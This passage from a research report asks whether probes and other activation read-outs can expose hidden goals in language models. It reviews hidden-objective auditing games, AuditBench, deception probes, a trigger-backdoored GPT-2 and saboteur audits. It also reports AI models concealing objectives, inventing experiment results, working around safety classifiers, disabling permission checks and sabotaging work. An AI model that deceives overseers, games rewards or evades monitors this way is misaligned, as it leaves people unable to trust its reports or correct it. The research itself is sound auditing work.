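Prediction errors also stay the same, because the potentials cancel when we substitute the new rewards and values into the formula for δ. On the day when a sign at s1 shows that the exit reward is only 5, the first set of potentials changes the value of s1 from 4.5 to 4.5 − 9 = −4.5, but the error on reaching the sign is 0.9 × (−4.5) − 0 = −4.05, as before. A read-out of the model's response to news may therefore be more informative than a read-out of its estimate of how well things are going.

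Even a perfect read-out of prediction errors can't distinguish between two goals that agree in every situation tested. If a game always places the coin at the exit, for example, any prediction error about reaching the coin is also one about reaching the exit. To tell the two goals apart, the developer has to think of moving the coin.

### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether investigators can find a goal without knowing in advance what to look for. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of them received the model's weights and a sample of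 its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

The result shows that investigators can find a hidden objective, but the successful teams received the weights and training data together, so their success doesn't show how much reading the activations helped. Later work with automated investigators better separates the effects of the tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

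Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search tool were key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it from the model's behaviour in chat. Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to score them, which may make the success rates too optimistic.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about some 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these biases, and finally to resist questions about its motives. They left five biases out of the second stage, but the model learned to exploit those too. This is good evidence of a goal in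 this report's sense, because the behaviour extended beyond the examples of exploitation.

In their automated tests, the finished model almost never admitted the objective. The researchers then searched its activations with a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original Llama, and found a feature that was active both when the model exploited any of several biases and on the invented documents. If the model had one underlying objective, one would hope to find a single feature like this, linking film recommendations to decimal places.

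But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an alarm based on it would go off in ordinary chemistry lessons. Sheshadri and colleagues also already knew the objective when they picked the feature, and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. They report no test of switching the feature off.

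### Internal tools across many hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* suggests that the original game was unusually favourable to internal tools. Its 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without one extra tool, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

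The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used no activations. With this tool, another AI wrote many varied openings, the model continued them as plain text outside its usual chat format, and the investigator read the results.

The five tools that used activations did much worse, and their effect depended on the models' training. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then received the weaker training in concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Marks and colleagues had also used documents to teach their model about the biases, and training on documents seems to leave traces that interpretability tools detect easily. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between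 the two sets of results.

When one tool steered models towards honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems in a model that cheated by hardcoding the answers to tests. The investigator had this relevant evidence but asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

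None of the five tools reads value, so *AuditBench* is only indirect evidence about value read-outs. It does show that the first step of the procedure, naming the right goal, is hard. Testing that goal is fairly easy once someone has named it, but an investigator who starts with a list of active features has to work out what the goal is.

### Detecting dishonesty

Probes for deception score much better. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70 to 80% accurate on models above 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

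These probes detect dishonesty, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a misaligned goal. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal without deceiving anyone. Conversely, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model asserting that the moon landing was faked when its instructions called for it. Its reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false and thought the request did little harm. A good deception probe should flag this, even though the model was following instructions. Haralambiev argues that probes can also miss a model that regards its harmful aim as good.

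A probe for harmful plans would come closer to detecting a goal. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) looked for such plans in a model that feeds its own activations back to itself as "latent thoughts" before answering, so nobody can read its reasoning as text. The model was a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, trained on stories about social situations with two artificial trigger tokens. The first trigger accompanied training examples of immoral reasoning, and the second allowed the model to act on that reasoning.

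The model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with neither trigger and 91.7% of the time with only the first. With both, it gave immoral answers 87.6% of the time. So the first trigger put the model into a state that looked harmless but would have led to immoral answers if the second had appeared. An advantage of this design is that it defines the hidden state by what the model would do, so no one has to interpret the latent thoughts.

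Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, where the model's answers differ. Ramjee then tested the probes on distinguishing prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with neither, where the answers to both kinds of prompt are nearly always moral. The probes were right 89.4% of the time on the first latent thought. Accuracy fell with each further thought and reached 58.3% on the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it as it prepares a moral answer.

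A simpler explanation is that the probe detected traces of the first trigger, which appears in only one set of prompts in each comparison. Such a probe would also transfer, and its accuracy would probably fall as the traces faded. In the examples Ramjee plots, the second trigger by itself hardly changed the latent thoughts, which suggests that a token needn't leave a strong trace, but the model had learned that this trigger meant nothing on its own. A third trigger that changed the model's reasoning in some harmless way would be a better control. If the probe reacted to that trigger as well, it would be detecting triggers rather than harmful plans.

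### Internal features in system cards

By 2026 Anthropic was using read-outs like these in its assessments of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being evaluated, and ran them on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. An AI system grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people reviewed the worst. Training a model against a read-out can make the read-out unreliable, and Anthropic never used the scores as a direct training signal.

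The company's main finding was that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that its activations indicated it was aware of breaking the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes similar evidence from an earlier model, with features for concealment and strategic manipulation. These findings help distinguish a knowing violation from an honest mistake. They don't show that the model had a goal of its own, since a model can knowingly break a rule to finish the task it was given.

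Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a system that turns an activation into a short English description, on Mythos 5.1. In one session, the model wrote a new computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code. The descriptions of its activations at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript already showed that the runs never happened. The read-out added evidence that the model internally represented the runs as invented, but because the autoencoder writes fluent English, it may also add a plausible story that the activation doesn't contain.

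In another case, which bears more directly on goals, the model gave good support over many simulated months to a user who had become dependent on it. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions repeatedly presented it as a graded exercise. "Help the user" and "satisfy the grader" would produce the same behaviour here, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the end" do when the coin is at the exit. To tell these goals apart, Anthropic would need situations that the model takes to be ungraded. Anthropic found that the earlier Mythos 5 was less aware of graders in deployment settings, and that steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

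Such situations are getting harder to build. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, internal read-outs linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This omission is serious for anyone using the procedure, because a model that recognises the moved coin as a test may behave differently, and perhaps value things differently, when the test is over.

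Anthropic judged that none of the patterns it found in Mythos 5.1's activations indicated a significant misalignment concern. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had flagged them, so they show what can happen but not how often. Around this time, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low. It cited recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, so behaviour seems to have influenced the estimate more than activations did.

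### How many alarms would be true

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and a read-out flags 95% of bad cases and 5% of good ones. Among 100,000 cases, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged cases, or about 2%, are bad.

This would be an excellent probe by the standards of the field. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in good and bad cases, these rates correspond to an AUC of 0.99. If the developer raised the threshold until only 0.1% of good cases set off the probe, about 37% of alarms would be true, but the probe would catch only 58% of bad cases.

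A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If a behavioural test had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about 27% of the cases that failed both checks would be bad. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a strange prompt can produce both an odd activation and an odd answer.

Experiments usually include many bad cases, which hides this problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. With three bad models in five and the same 95% and 5% rates, 97% of alarms would be true. The auditor used only the models' behaviour and identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two. Those two still raised some suspicion, and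 one of them had given a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor.

The automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 transcripts. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A developer with a value read-out should probably also treat an alarm as a reason to read the transcript that raised it, since an average can hide a goal that matters only in rare situations. However, the saboteurs made no special effort to hide, so reading transcripts may work less well against a model that does.

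### Whether there is a single goal to find

The best argument for read-outs is that they don't depend on what a model says about itself. Developers can train a model to deny its objective, as the replication of the hidden-objective game shows. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A flawed read-out can still add information to flawed self-reports if the two fail in different cases.

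Sceptics doubt that a model has one goal, stored in one place, that a read-out could find. Turner and Grietzer, for example, describe the maze-solving mouse as having several drives whose strength depends on the situation. Evidence from recent language models gives this doubt some support. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with permission checks disabled, and Anthropic concluded that it was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing an aim of its own. Treutlein and colleagues describe much of the misbehaviour in their audit as diffuse and erratic. A search for one hidden objective would find little in either case, although developers would want to prevent the behaviour in both.

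The shared feature in the hidden-objective replication is evidence against the sceptics' view. But that model was trained on documents that presented its many habits as parts of one scheme, so it was more likely than most to represent them together. The sceptics are probably right about most models that nobody has trained to have a particular goal. A developer can still use the four steps to answer a narrower question, such as whether a coding model's value estimate is higher for passing the tests than for fixing the bug. The answer might not hold outside coding.

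### What dedicated or mixed coding would change

If a few units carried a model's estimate for a suspected goal and little else, a detector would take little compute to run and be easy to check. The developer could record those units, switch them off and see whether the model stopped pursuing the goal. Irrelevant topics would rarely trigger the detector. But it would depend on those few units, so it could fail if further training moved the signal elsewhere. The developer would also have to find the units again in any model trained from a different random start.

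Linear mixing makes false alarms more likely but leaves the signal readable. Suppose one unit's activation is g + c, where g is the signal for the goal and c is the amount of chemistry in the text, and a second unit's activation is c. A developer who monitors only the first unit will get an alarm for every chemistry lesson, but subtracting the second unit's activation from the first gives g. Training a probe to do this subtraction requires examples in which the goal and the chemistry vary separately, and examples of a goal that nobody has seen are hard to obtain.

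Nonlinear mixing is a worse problem. If one set of units encodes the goal during coding and another encodes it when the model writes emails, a probe fitted to coding will be useless for emails, just as a valence read-out from the ventral hippocampus would be useless for new rewards. Finding no sign of the goal with this probe could be falsely reassuring.

Signals can also exist in many copies. Boxo and colleagues searched for a direction that tracks deception, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A monitor that reads several copies at once is less likely to lose the signal by accident, but an ablation is more likely to miss some of it. Some of the later directions may track things that merely accompany deception, such as a persuasive tone, and a detector that pooled all the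 directions would pick those up too.

A transfer test can show which kind of code a detector relies on, as it does for brain cells. The test requires models with known bad goals, and for now these are mostly models that researchers trained to have them. *AuditBench* warns that such narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations, so a read-out that passes the test on an implanted goal may miss one that developed gradually.
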